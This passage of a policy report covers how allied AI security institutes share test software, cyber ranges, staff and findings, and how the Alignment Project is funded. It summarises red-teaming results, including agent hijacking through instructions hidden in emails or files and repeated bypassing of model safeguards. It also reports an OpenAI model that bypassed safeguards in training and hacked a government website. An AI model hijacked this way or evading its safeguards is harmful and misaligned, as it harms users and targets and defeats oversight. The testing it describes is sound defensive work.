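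In May 2026 the UK committed £894,000 to the partnership, which the government said would give researchers at both centres access to world-class computing. At £1.26 per chip-hour, the whole sum would pay for all of Isambard-AI for only about five days, so it is more likely to cover staff and coordination, with each side providing computing from its existing machines. The government did not say how many hours French researchers would receive, or mention any AI security project that would use them.

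### Test software and simulated networks

Open-source software is the easiest thing for an institute to share. The UK institute released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, in 2024. Anyone can download and change it for free.

A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks, such as a set of questions or a program with a hidden flaw. The solver controls how the model works on each task, including whether it can use tools or try again after a mistake. The scorer checks the result. Inspect keeps a log of each attempt, so a second team can see whether the model failed because the task was hard or because the software broke. The same test can run on models from different companies.

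An ally can use Inspect without an agreement, because its researchers can download the code, connect a model, and choose and run tasks. The UK pays to write and maintain the software, which it would need anyway, and each new user adds almost nothing to the cost. The UK also gains when outsiders find faults or write new tests. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation, helped create Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the framework. This is one of the clearest examples of British and Canadian researchers building something together in this field, though it doesn't depend on the 2024 agreement between the governments.

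Developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score is then a poor measure of its ability. Institutes can avoid this by sharing the framework openly and keeping the most important tasks private. Two institutes that both use Inspect can exchange a private test as a small set of files, without rebuilding it for a different system.

Simulated computer networks are among the most expensive things to share. Such a network, often called a cyber range, imitates the systems of a company or public body, with servers, staff accounts, security software and deliberate weaknesses. Testers give an AI model access to one machine and a goal, such as stealing a file from another, and record how far it gets. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers have to repeat the exercise many times, wiping and rebuilding the network after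 each attempt. Security specialists must also design a plausible route through the network and check that it works.

An institute could share a range by sending a full copy, but the ally would need suitable hardware and engineers, and the institute would lose control of a detailed set of attack routes. It could instead let allied testers connect remotely to the original, or run the test itself and send only the results. Sending only the results is simplest for the ally, but the ally couldn't check much.

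Whoever runs the range also has to keep the model inside it. AFP reported that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. A government that accepts a copy of another country's range would have to recheck the copy's isolation, because its own networks would be at risk if the model escaped.

No public record seems to show one AI security institute giving another a range, but allied defence laboratories have worked together on related problems. In 2024 the UK, US and Canada signed a defence research agreement covering AI and cyber security, and they already had a joint project to train AI to defend networks without human help (Computer Weekly's *UK, US and Canada to collaborate on AI and cyber security*). A defence research body in each country manages that country's part. The three governments can evidently do sensitive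 technical work together without sharing a building, although their defence research bodies have had decades to develop the necessary procedures.

### Staff

Partners can use secondments, or temporary postings, to share skills that are hard to write down, such as getting a model to perform at its best in a test. Short visits are easier to arrange, but visitors usually see less of the daily work.

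In an ordinary secondment, the two institutes first agree on the job and how long it will last. The home institute continues to employ the person and pay the salary, which the host sometimes reimburses. The host directs the daily work and provides equipment. The institutes must also agree on who pays for travel and housing, and who owns anything the person writes or invents. The AI security agreements mostly leave these points open. Under the Australia–Singapore rule that each side pays its own costs, the home institute would normally pay the salary.

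Both governments may need to vet the person. The home government can confirm an existing security clearance, but the host decides whether to accept it and which systems the person may use. That is probably easiest among the Five Eyes countries, which already exchange intelligence staff. Someone without clearance could still work on public software or openly available models.

An institute that lends a specialist to a partner for a year can lose more than the value of that person's salary. If the UK institute sent five specialists abroad, it would lose nearly 5% of its technical staff. A smaller institute might lose its only expert in a subject. The host gets help immediately, while the home institute has to wait for the specialist to return with new knowledge.

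There seems to be no public record of a named person moving between two AI security institutes under these agreements. France and the UK have gone further in science generally. Along with the supercomputing money, the UK promised £300,000 and France €330,000 to help early-career researchers live and work in both countries. To make exchanges routine, the AI security institutes would need a similar fund that researchers could apply to, even if it covered only a few people a year.

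### Findings

The findings that partners share include test results, methods and warnings about new dangers. An institute usually starts sharing them after it has tested a model and checked the results. Staff first remove anything that the developer's access terms bar them from passing on. They can then send a detailed version to an ally and publish a shorter one. This takes little besides staff time, and the institute can still use everything it shares. The main risk is a leak, which could help attackers or make the developer less willing to provide its next model.

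There is much better evidence that governments share findings than that they share computing or staff. Results were published from the joint American and British tests of two models in 2024, and other institutes have cooperated on narrower subjects. Australia and Canada led work on the risks of AI-generated content in the international network of institutes. They then signed a memorandum to exchange information on "methods, tools and evaluations" and to do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*.

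Publishing a method can reach more allies than a bilateral agreement, because countries without an agreement can use it too. Reuters reported that the UK planned to publish its best practice for evaluating models at a July 2026 meeting of the institutes, after other countries asked to learn from the UK institute's test of Claude Mythos. Bilateral channels are more useful for details nobody wants to publish, such as the exact weakness a model found in widely used software.

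An institute can share findings only about models it has been able to test. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The UK institute also disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The following month, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

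This limits what the UK can offer its other partners. It can share methods and results with Canada, but it cannot give Canada access to a closed model without the developer's permission. If American companies stopped giving the UK early access, Canada and Australia would also lose any early findings the UK might have shared with them.

### Is there a joint AI security laboratory?

No two governments seem to own an AI security laboratory together. The Franco-German centre that Inria and DFKI are creating comes closest, but it belongs to the two research organisations. The UK is a member of EuroHPC, a European partnership that shares supercomputers for purposes much broader than AI security.

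Governments could share a facility in three ways, all of which they already use in other research. They could build a joint site, as the members of the particle physics laboratory CERN have done. They could give each other access to national sites. Under a 2026 biomedical partnership, for instance, British and French researchers will be able to use both the Diamond Light Source and Synchrotron SOLEIL, which produce intense light for studying materials and living cells. Or they could let allied researchers log in remotely, as the AIRR does for its users in the UK.

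A joint site would cost the most. The partners would have to pay for a building, secure networks and permanent staff, and agree on who owns the equipment. A machine as large as Isambard-AI would cost about £300 million for the first five years. A joint site would also take the longest to start. The UK needed about two years to fund and open Isambard-AI on its own, and two governments would first have to negotiate rules for running the site. Once open, it could work very quickly, because staff could discuss a worrying result the same afternoon. A single secure building could protect secrets well, but both governments would have to trust everyone allowed in, and one breach could expose the secrets of both.

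Reciprocal access is much cheaper because the sites already exist. Each host can keep its most sensitive material at home, let visitors see it under supervision and refuse them entry if necessary. Vetting and travel would delay the first visit, perhaps by months, though a researcher with the right clearance could return more quickly. However, both countries need something worth visiting. In 2024 Canada had much less computing to offer than the UK, so an equal exchange of machine time would have been difficult, but Canada could have offered its researchers' expertise in return.

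Remote access is the cheapest and fastest design, since nobody has to move and the AIRR can admit a user within days or weeks. It is also the weakest for secrecy, because the host can control its own machine and record what users do but has less control over the user's computer and the room it is in. Remote access therefore suits tests of open models, work with public software and large experiments that contain no dangerous details.

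For now, the institutes probably don't need a joint site. They could do ordinary work remotely and visit each other only to use material that should not leave the host's building. A joint site would make sense only if two governments were ready to fund the same work for many years. A shared cyber range would be a better first investment. It is expensive enough to justify sharing the cost, and the partners could put it in an existing secure building in one country and reserve places for testers from the other.

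## Which country does which part of the work?

The agreements rarely assign specific jobs to countries. Most national bodies have taken on the work they could already do well, and the resulting division of labour is clearest for the UK, the US and Canada.

### National roles

The UK institute concentrates on testing the most advanced models, and it writes many of its own tests. According to UK AISI, it tests for cyber risks with short tasks at four levels of difficulty, which measure single skills, and with simulated networks, which show whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack. The institute also tries to break the safeguards of commercial models and tells the developers what it finds. It does this so that governments learn about the risks and companies can make their products more secure, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model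 security*.

The US centre, which is part of the measurement agency NIST, combines testing with work on standards. It can also borrow experts from other parts of the US government. When it tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Some of its work serves a more national purpose. For example, it measured how far Chinese developers were behind American ones when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025.

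Canada mainly contributes academic research, which its institute funds through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. When the Cabinet Office announced the renewed partnership in October 2026, it described Canada's research strengths and Britain's testing expertise as complementary. The pairing is sensible because academics can spend a year studying why a model misbehaves or how to train a safer one, while testers may have only a few weeks with a model before its release. Most academics would be less useful for urgent or secret tests.

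The other partners have less distinct roles. Australia has worked on AI-generated content and cyber risks, Germany is strongest in cybersecurity, France coordinates its existing laboratories, and Japan concentrates on evaluation methods and standards.

These roles overlap, and the agreements do not reserve any subject, such as biological weapons, for one country. The best evidence of how two governments divide the work in practice comes from joint model tests by the UK and US.

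### The joint tests of 2024

The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024 and then OpenAI's o1. They had access to each model for a limited time and gave the companies their findings before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and how to interpret the results.

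In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed an action, and the program carried it out on an isolated computer and included the result in the next message to the model. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. Both teams used this design, with small differences between subjects, according to their technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

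The table gives the main published results. The figure in brackets is the score of the best other model in the same test.

| Subject | Tester | Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber | UK | "Apprentice" tasks from a set of 47 public and private challenges | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36%, as the reports differ (46%) |
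| Biology | US | Public multiple-choice questions on practical research | Similar to other models | Similar to the best other models |
| Biology | UK | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| AI development | US | Improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software | UK | Private software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Reasoning | UK | Private general reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
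| Safeguards | US | Public methods of bypassing them | Bypassed in most cases | Not part of the joint test |
| Safeguards | UK | Public and private methods of bypassing them | Routinely bypassed | Not part of the joint test |

The two cyber results for Sonnet seem to conflict, since the upgraded model did slightly worse than its best rival in the American test and better in the British one. Both institutes gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a pass. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American challenges, against 14 for the best other model. Of the 14 British "apprentice" tasks, which were meant to need the skills of someone with one to three years' experience, Sonnet apparently solved five and its older version four. One more or one fewer success would have changed either ranking.

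The institutes agreed more clearly about safeguards. Both got Sonnet to answer requests it should have refused. The UK institute used some private methods that the US centre did not, so their agreement is better evidence than one team repeating its own tests would be.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 mostly performed about as well as the other models, but solved three cryptography challenges that none of them could. It gives o1 a score of 36% on the British apprentice tasks, ten points behind the best other model. The full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46%, which would put o1 level with that model. One of the figures is presumably a mistake or comes from an earlier run. Readers would have had a way to tell which if the US centre had repeated the British test.

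The version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Both teams changed their agents to help it recover from errors and warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher.

The institutes published the Sonnet results four weeks after that model's release and the o1 results about two weeks after o1's. They did not judge whether either model was safe to release. The UK institute withheld its biology findings both times, probably because details of what a model can do with dangerous organisms could help an attacker. It could have shared them privately with the US centre, but outsiders can judge only the American part of the biology work.

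### Safeguards and AI agents in 2025

In January 2025 the US centre organised a test of agent hijacking, and British testers joined it. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website so that an AI agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack worked on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while the best attack from the joint exercise worked 81% of the time. The testers developed their attacks on one set of simulated office tasks and measured them on others, so the higher figure doesn't come from tailoring the attacks to the scored tasks.

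The US centre released its improved test software publicly. The exercise is good evidence that the older tests made systems seem safer than they were, but the published account does not separate the British and American testers' contributions. The two bodies later worked with the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers on a paper about a large public competition to attack AI agents, which NIST describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

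Later in 2025 the two governments divided their work on OpenAI's products by subject. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US centre looked for ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May to August its staff met with OpenAI about once a week, submitted more than a dozen detailed reports and retested after the company made changes. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger.

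The two bodies' work overlapped more at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that both evaluated several versions of one defence, a set of filters that detect attempts to get dangerous help from a model. They found several ways around the filters, one of which led Anthropic to redesign them. Anthropic does not say which team found which weakness, or how many both teams found, information that would help show what a second team adds.

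Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which had an interest in showing that they cooperated and fixed the problems. The American government confirmed only the outline. NIST's short notice *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the American centre's research with "concrete security improvements" and says that the centre completed the research in partnership with the UK institute.

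### A Chinese model in 2026

The two governments published another joint test on 23 July 2026, this time of Kimi K3, also from Moonshot AI. That was a week after the model's launch and shortly before the date by which the company planned to let anyone download it. Governments could therefore learn what the model could do before they lost any chance of restricting access to it.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs website code in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far a model could get toward turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it for an average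 of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended business systems without human help if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real networks can be much harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

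The assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based the model's overall cyber score on the browser test alone. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the comparison reflects the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

Unlike the 2024 reports, this one credits every result to both institutes, so it is unclear who ran the simulated network or whether either institute gave the other a copy. The UK institute also planned to run its own tests once Moonshot released the model for download.

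The two governments may have done more joint work since then. In October 2026 The Indian Express reported that the UK institute was working with the American government and developers to assess the latest models, though it was unclear from the announcement whether the two governments would publish anything together. Joint publication may have become less likely by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

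### Should allies specialise or repeat each other's tests?

Suppose two institutes are worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and each can run one test of a new model. Suppose also that when a danger is present, one test misses it 20% of the time.

The institutes could specialise, with one testing for biological dangers and the other for cyber dangers. Each would have a 20% chance of missing a given danger in its field. If both tested for biological dangers instead, and their tests were fully independent, the chance of both missing a given danger would fall to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But they would miss every cyber danger.

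Repeating the biology test cuts the biology miss rate from 20% to 4% but raises the cyber miss rate from 20% to 100%. The 16-point drop is a fifth of the 80-point rise, so repetition is better only if cyber danger matters less than a fifth as much as biological danger, measured by the likelihood of each danger multiplied by the harm that would follow if the institutes missed it.

The same calculation works for other miss rates. If a test misses a danger with probability *m*, repeating it is better only when the second field matters less than *m* times as much as the first. That threshold is a half for a poor test that misses half of all dangers, and a twentieth for a very good test that misses 5%. Institutes therefore have more reason to repeat a test when they don't trust it.

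They also have to ask how independent the second test is. If both teams use the same questions and software, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that when the first team misses a biological danger, the second team misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%. Both teams would then miss it 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6). The gain from repetition would fall from 16 percentage points to 8, and cyber danger would have to matter less than a tenth as much as biological danger for repetition to be worthwhile.

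US AISI and UK AISI used the same basic agent design in 2024, and US AISI rebuilt its cyber test for o1 on Inspect, UK AISI's software. If that design had kept a model from showing what it could do, both institutes would have underestimated the model. They acknowledged in the o1 report that their margins of error did not include the effect of using a different agent. But their tasks were mostly different, so one bad set of questions was less likely to mislead them both.

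In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore came closer to simply repeating each other's work. They each ran the same three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and their experts met weekly to compare their work. One test covered fourteen languages. NIST reported that members of the international network knew at least two tests were probably too easy for current models, but they wanted to learn how to run tests jointly rather than discover anything new about Llama.

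Repeating tests has benefits that the invented example leaves out. A second test can catch a false alarm or a missed danger, and a government may need a second result to be confident enough to ask a company to delay a product. Repetition also maintains expertise in more than one country. If the US centre left all biological testing to the UK and the UK then lost access to American models, neither country could do the work properly for some time. Specialisation also depends on each country sharing its findings, and the most dangerous findings may be the hardest to share.

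On balance, the 2024 approach was good for two institutes with limited time. They covered the same subjects with mostly different tasks, so they got some of the benefit of a second opinion without running every test twice. They could improve on it by repeating a few important tests exactly and having the second team build its own agent for those tests.

### Should the UK be the hub?

When more than two countries work together, one institute could do most of the testing and share its methods and findings with the rest. The UK has moved towards this role, and Liz Kendall's April 2026 plan to work with France, Germany and Canada was an early step. She called such countries "middle powers", meaning they have influence but are not superpowers.

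Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further at the end of November, telling senior MPs that he was opening the UK institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help make advanced models safe. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also promises that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The statement does not say which countries could use the institute, what they could ask it to do or who would pay.

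Countries have good reasons to accept such an offer. The UK institute already has experienced testers, software that others use and working relationships with the main developers. A small country would need years to build the same thing, if it could hire the staff at all. Companies might also prefer to give early access to one trusted body rather than twenty, since every extra tester adds a risk of leaks. A country with no testers is much better off with a British test that misses a fifth of dangers than with no test.

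The UK also has less commercial interest in the results than the US does. The Indian Express describes it as home to no major AI developer, which is roughly right if London-based Google DeepMind counts as American because of its owner. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines. Microsoft supports the Alignment Project, so he isn't neutral, but his view suggests that at least one large American firm would accept British leadership.

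The main argument against a British hub is that it would depend on American companies and, increasingly, on the American government. When Kendall set out the middle powers policy, she insisted that it did not weaken the UK's relationship with the US, where five companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters. The White House reportedly asked in September to review new models before British testers did, and this may not have been a one-off. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a senior American official who told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

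The UK institute still had some access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and was testing newer models by October, so delay is a more likely problem than exclusion. If American officials use most of the time before a release, British testers have little left, and a country that relies on the UK's results gets them even later.

The US could be the hub, because the companies and much of the secret expertise are there. But its centre is small, and control is moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would answer directly to two of the president's advisers. Allies may hesitate to rely on a body that has stopped publishing and whose leaders work closely with politicians. They could raise a similar objection to the UK institute, which now belongs to the department that serves the prime minister.

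A hub would also spread its mistakes. If six governments rely on one British test and it misses a danger, all six miss it. The hub's staff could also be overstretched. If five countries each needed the equivalent of four full-time testers, they would take up almost a fifth of the UK institute's technical staff. In an emergency, British ministers would have to decide whose request came first, and they would probably choose their own country's.

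Sharing methods through a hub is safer than sharing verdicts, since each country can check a method and run the test itself. But shared methods would make the tests less independent, which is the problem in the invented example. The UK could reduce this problem by giving other institutes its software and training while encouraging them to write their own tasks. Canada could ask its academics to look for flaws in the British tests, and Germany could build cyber tasks that the UK institute never sees until both have their results. That would cost more than relying on the UK for everything, but the partners would have some protection if the British tests were wrong or the UK lost access to a model.

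## How do technology firms pay for the research?

Technology firms mostly support AI security research in kind rather than with cash. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is the only company cash payment with a published value in the programmes that governments and firms support together. The project is also the clearest case of co-funding between allies, because the UK, Canada and Australia back it alongside OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

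### The Alignment Project

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The UK institute launched the project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million to fund more of this research outside the companies that build the models. The first backers included the Canadian institute, CIFAR, AWS, Anthropic, two British public research funders and several charities and private funds. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian institute and three other organisations joined in February 2026. New funding of £12 million brought the total to £27 million.

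At the launch, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in AWS credits, which let them run experiments on Amazon's computers for free. It also offered venture capital, or private investment in return for part-ownership of a company, to researchers who wanted to turn their work into a business. Nobody seems to have published the value of any investment made this way.

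Anthropic's contribution is less clear. The department named only AWS as a source of computing, but Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was also providing some. The project's website now offers both cloud computing and "API credits", which are credits for using AI models. Anthropic sells access to its models through an API, so it is probably contributing these credits.

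### How the money reaches researchers

The UK institute ran one competition for the whole fund. It accepted applications until 10 September 2025, six weeks after the launch, and received more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101.

The shortlisted applicants then worked with the institute's staff on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. On 20 February 2026, British ministers announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

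Applicants had at most a 7.5% chance of receiving funding, rising to 59% for those who were shortlisted. Staff rejected most applicants before anyone had written a full proposal. In at least 34 countries, no applicant received funding.

Some contributors' money reaches the researchers separately. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the project's backers, helps to administer OpenAI's $7.5 million grant. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would only pay for more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. This is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI's support became public on the same day as the awards.

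Canada's contribution probably all stays in Canada. Davidson (2025) wrote in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that the Canadian institute would give up to C$1 million, through CIFAR, "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research". Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR then funded four Canadian projects under its own research programme with the Canadian institute. Canada had announced the money as a contribution to a British project, but in practice it had promised to pay for Canadian research within an international competition.

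The Alignment Project is only partly a pooled fund. Its backers share a call for proposals and a review process, but at least one government, Canada's, pays its own researchers. This makes it easier for a government to join, since ministers don't have to explain why taxpayers' money is going abroad. But the UK institute cannot move the Canadian money to a better proposal from another country.

Each Canadian project receives C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year, along with computing and expert support. The four grants total C$660,000. CIFAR may extend them for a second year, but extending all four would bring the cost to C$1.32 million, more than Canada pledged. The C$340,000 left from the pledge after the first year would cover two extensions.

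### What the grants pay for

One of the Canadian grants went to Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, who wants to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million attempts, a tester would have to run it about three million times to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Jiang plans to estimate these small probabilities with statistical tools developed for rare events. This kind of work still requires running models many times, so free credits can be worth a lot to researchers.

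Credits are much less useful to Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who also won a grant, because their theoretical work mostly requires salaries and time. They study how rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control, including what designers should let it remember or make it forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford need both money and computing to test a new training method at a meaningful scale. The method should make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

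Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the project's advisory board. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

LawZero has since received far more money directly from governments. Canada and Germany gave it C$300 million in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is about six times the Alignment Project's total funding, at the exchange rate Canada used when the project launched. BetaKit did not report any company money in the deal. Two allied governments can evidently finance large-scale AI security research without industry, although this money supports one organisation and is not part of a research agreement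 between national institutes.

### Do the credits count, and where did the £27 million go?

The AWS credits are probably additional to the £27 million. Davidson described a fund of over £15 million and listed the credits among the things provided "in addition". OpenAI described computing as an optional extra for projects that receive between £50,000 and £1 million. However, the Government of Canada (2025) gave a more exact launch total of £15.9 million (C$29 million) and named AWS among the investors behind it. AWS may have given cash too, but nobody has announced any. Davidson's account is more convincing because Davidson was writing for applicants, who needed to know what they could ask for, while the Canadian press release may just have listed the best-known backers.

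Official accounts also differ on whether the UK institute has awarded the £27 million. In February 2026 the institute and the government described the money as "available". Later, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, on the project's website, reported that over 60 projects had been awarded over £27 million in the first round.

The later claim is plausible. If the institute divided £27 million among 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, which is within the published range of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI also expected its contribution to pay for projects "in the current round".

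The government had said that the second round would open in summer 2026. By August applications were closed, and the institute wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This is further evidence that not much of the £27 million was left over, since the institute would otherwise have had less reason to drop the second round.

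The website isn't always precise, since it also dates the grants to 2025, before the government announced them. Still, the institute probably committed most or all of the money in the first round. If the institute pays in instalments, as is usual with research grants, researchers will have received less than that so far.

### Who paid what share?

The amounts are public for only three contributors. The table shows each one's share of the total if the AWS credits are part of the £27 million, and if they are additional to it, which would make the total £32 million. The shares are based on AWS and Canada giving the full amounts they offered.

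| Contributor | Amount | Share if credits are additional | Share if credits are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m in cash | 18% | 21% |
| AWS | Up to £5m in credits | 16% | 19% |
| Canadian institute, through CIFAR | Up to C$1m (about £0.55m) | 2% | 2% |
| All other backers | Unpublished | 65% | 59% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. OpenAI's money made up nearly half of the £12 million that arrived in February 2026, and would pay for about twelve average-sized grants.

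OpenAI and AWS together provide 33% of the larger total or 39% of the smaller one. Technology firms' share must be higher if the total includes contributions from Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither has published a figure.

The public share can't be calculated because the British and Australian contributions are also unpublished. Computer Weekly's *International AI Alignment effort tackles unpredictability* described the original £15 million as government funding, probably mistakenly, since the Canadian announcement attributed the money to a coalition that included charities and companies. The British government may well have provided most of it, but it hasn't said so.

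The £27 million also leaves out some public support. Staff at the UK institute help grantees shape their projects and discuss problems with them as the work goes on. The institute pays these staff from its own budget, so British taxpayers also contribute in kind.

### Agreements to share models and staff time

Some companies support research through agreements with a single national institute. These usually involve model access and staff time, with no published payment in either direction.

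Google DeepMind began letting the UK AI Security Institute test its most capable models in November 2023. On 11 December 2025, the two signed a memorandum of understanding that extended their work from testing to broader research. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) promised access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas", more joint research, technical discussions and joint publications.

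One research topic is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. If this text reflects how a model reached its answer, a monitor could read it for signs that the model is planning something harmful. Companies often hide the full text from customers, so outside researchers need a company's help to study it properly.

The two organisations will also study AI's effect on jobs. They plan to simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and sort the tasks by features such as complexity. Isaac and Larter list a third subject, AI that follows its instructions but harms the user's wellbeing. The last two subjects matter, but they go beyond the serious harms that AI security usually covers.

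The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* is a shorter account. It mentions shared data and ideas but not shared models, and leaves out the research on wellbeing. The institute described its list of subjects as initial, so the accounts don't necessarily conflict. The institute may also have considered model access part of the testing that Google DeepMind already allowed.

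Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements the company made with the US centre and the UK institute at the same time, in May 2026. Microsoft will work with the US centre to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. It will work with the UK institute to study how to evaluate dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots affect people who use them in sensitive situations.

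Microsoft announced the agreements together, but it described two separate projects and no work involving all three organisations. The two institutes could share their findings, but Microsoft did not say whether they would. This is a missed opportunity, since both governments will be studying the same company's models.

Companies also gain from these agreements. Microsoft said that testing for national security risks requires expertise that only governments have, and that it would use the results to improve its products. The institutes presumably pay their own testers. A firm that lets a government test its model therefore contributes to public research and receives expert advice. Neither agreement assigns a monetary value to what either side provides.

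### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government designed its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) to attract industry money. Ministers launched it at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024 with £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, a government fund for national security work (LASR, 2024). Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead* describes the model as "catalytic", meaning that the government pays first in the hope that companies will add more. The laboratory works mainly on protecting AI systems from attackers, but it also studies threats that AI poses to national security.

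Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists the UK institute, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast among the laboratory's partners. Plexal, an innovation consultancy, manages the laboratory's work with industry.

Cisco, an American networking and security company, became the first technology partner in 2025. Cisco's *Strengthening AI Security* says the company will contribute to research and knowledge sharing, but does not specify an amount of money. Cisco also supported a ten-week programme in which small British firms developed ways to protect AI agents and the systems they run on. Plexal offered these firms funding, mentoring and access to tools, but did not say how much of the support came from Cisco.

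A later programme on AI supply chains (the outside software, data and equipment that an AI system depends on) provides better evidence of industry funding. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* credits "Cisco and HM Government" as sponsors. Sponsorship can include staff time and equipment, but it normally involves money, so Cisco has probably put some money into the laboratory's work. It is unclear whether it gave a few thousand pounds or several million.

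The laboratory's foreign partnerships are even less developed. At the launch, the government said it would seek to work with the Five Eyes countries and NATO allies, but the list of partners contained only British organisations. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, will collaborate with academics in "close allied nations". There seems to be no public record of another government helping to fund the laboratory. For now it is a British programme with one large American company as a partner, and its work with GCHQ may make it hard to open much of the research to foreigners.

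### Nvidia's computing donation

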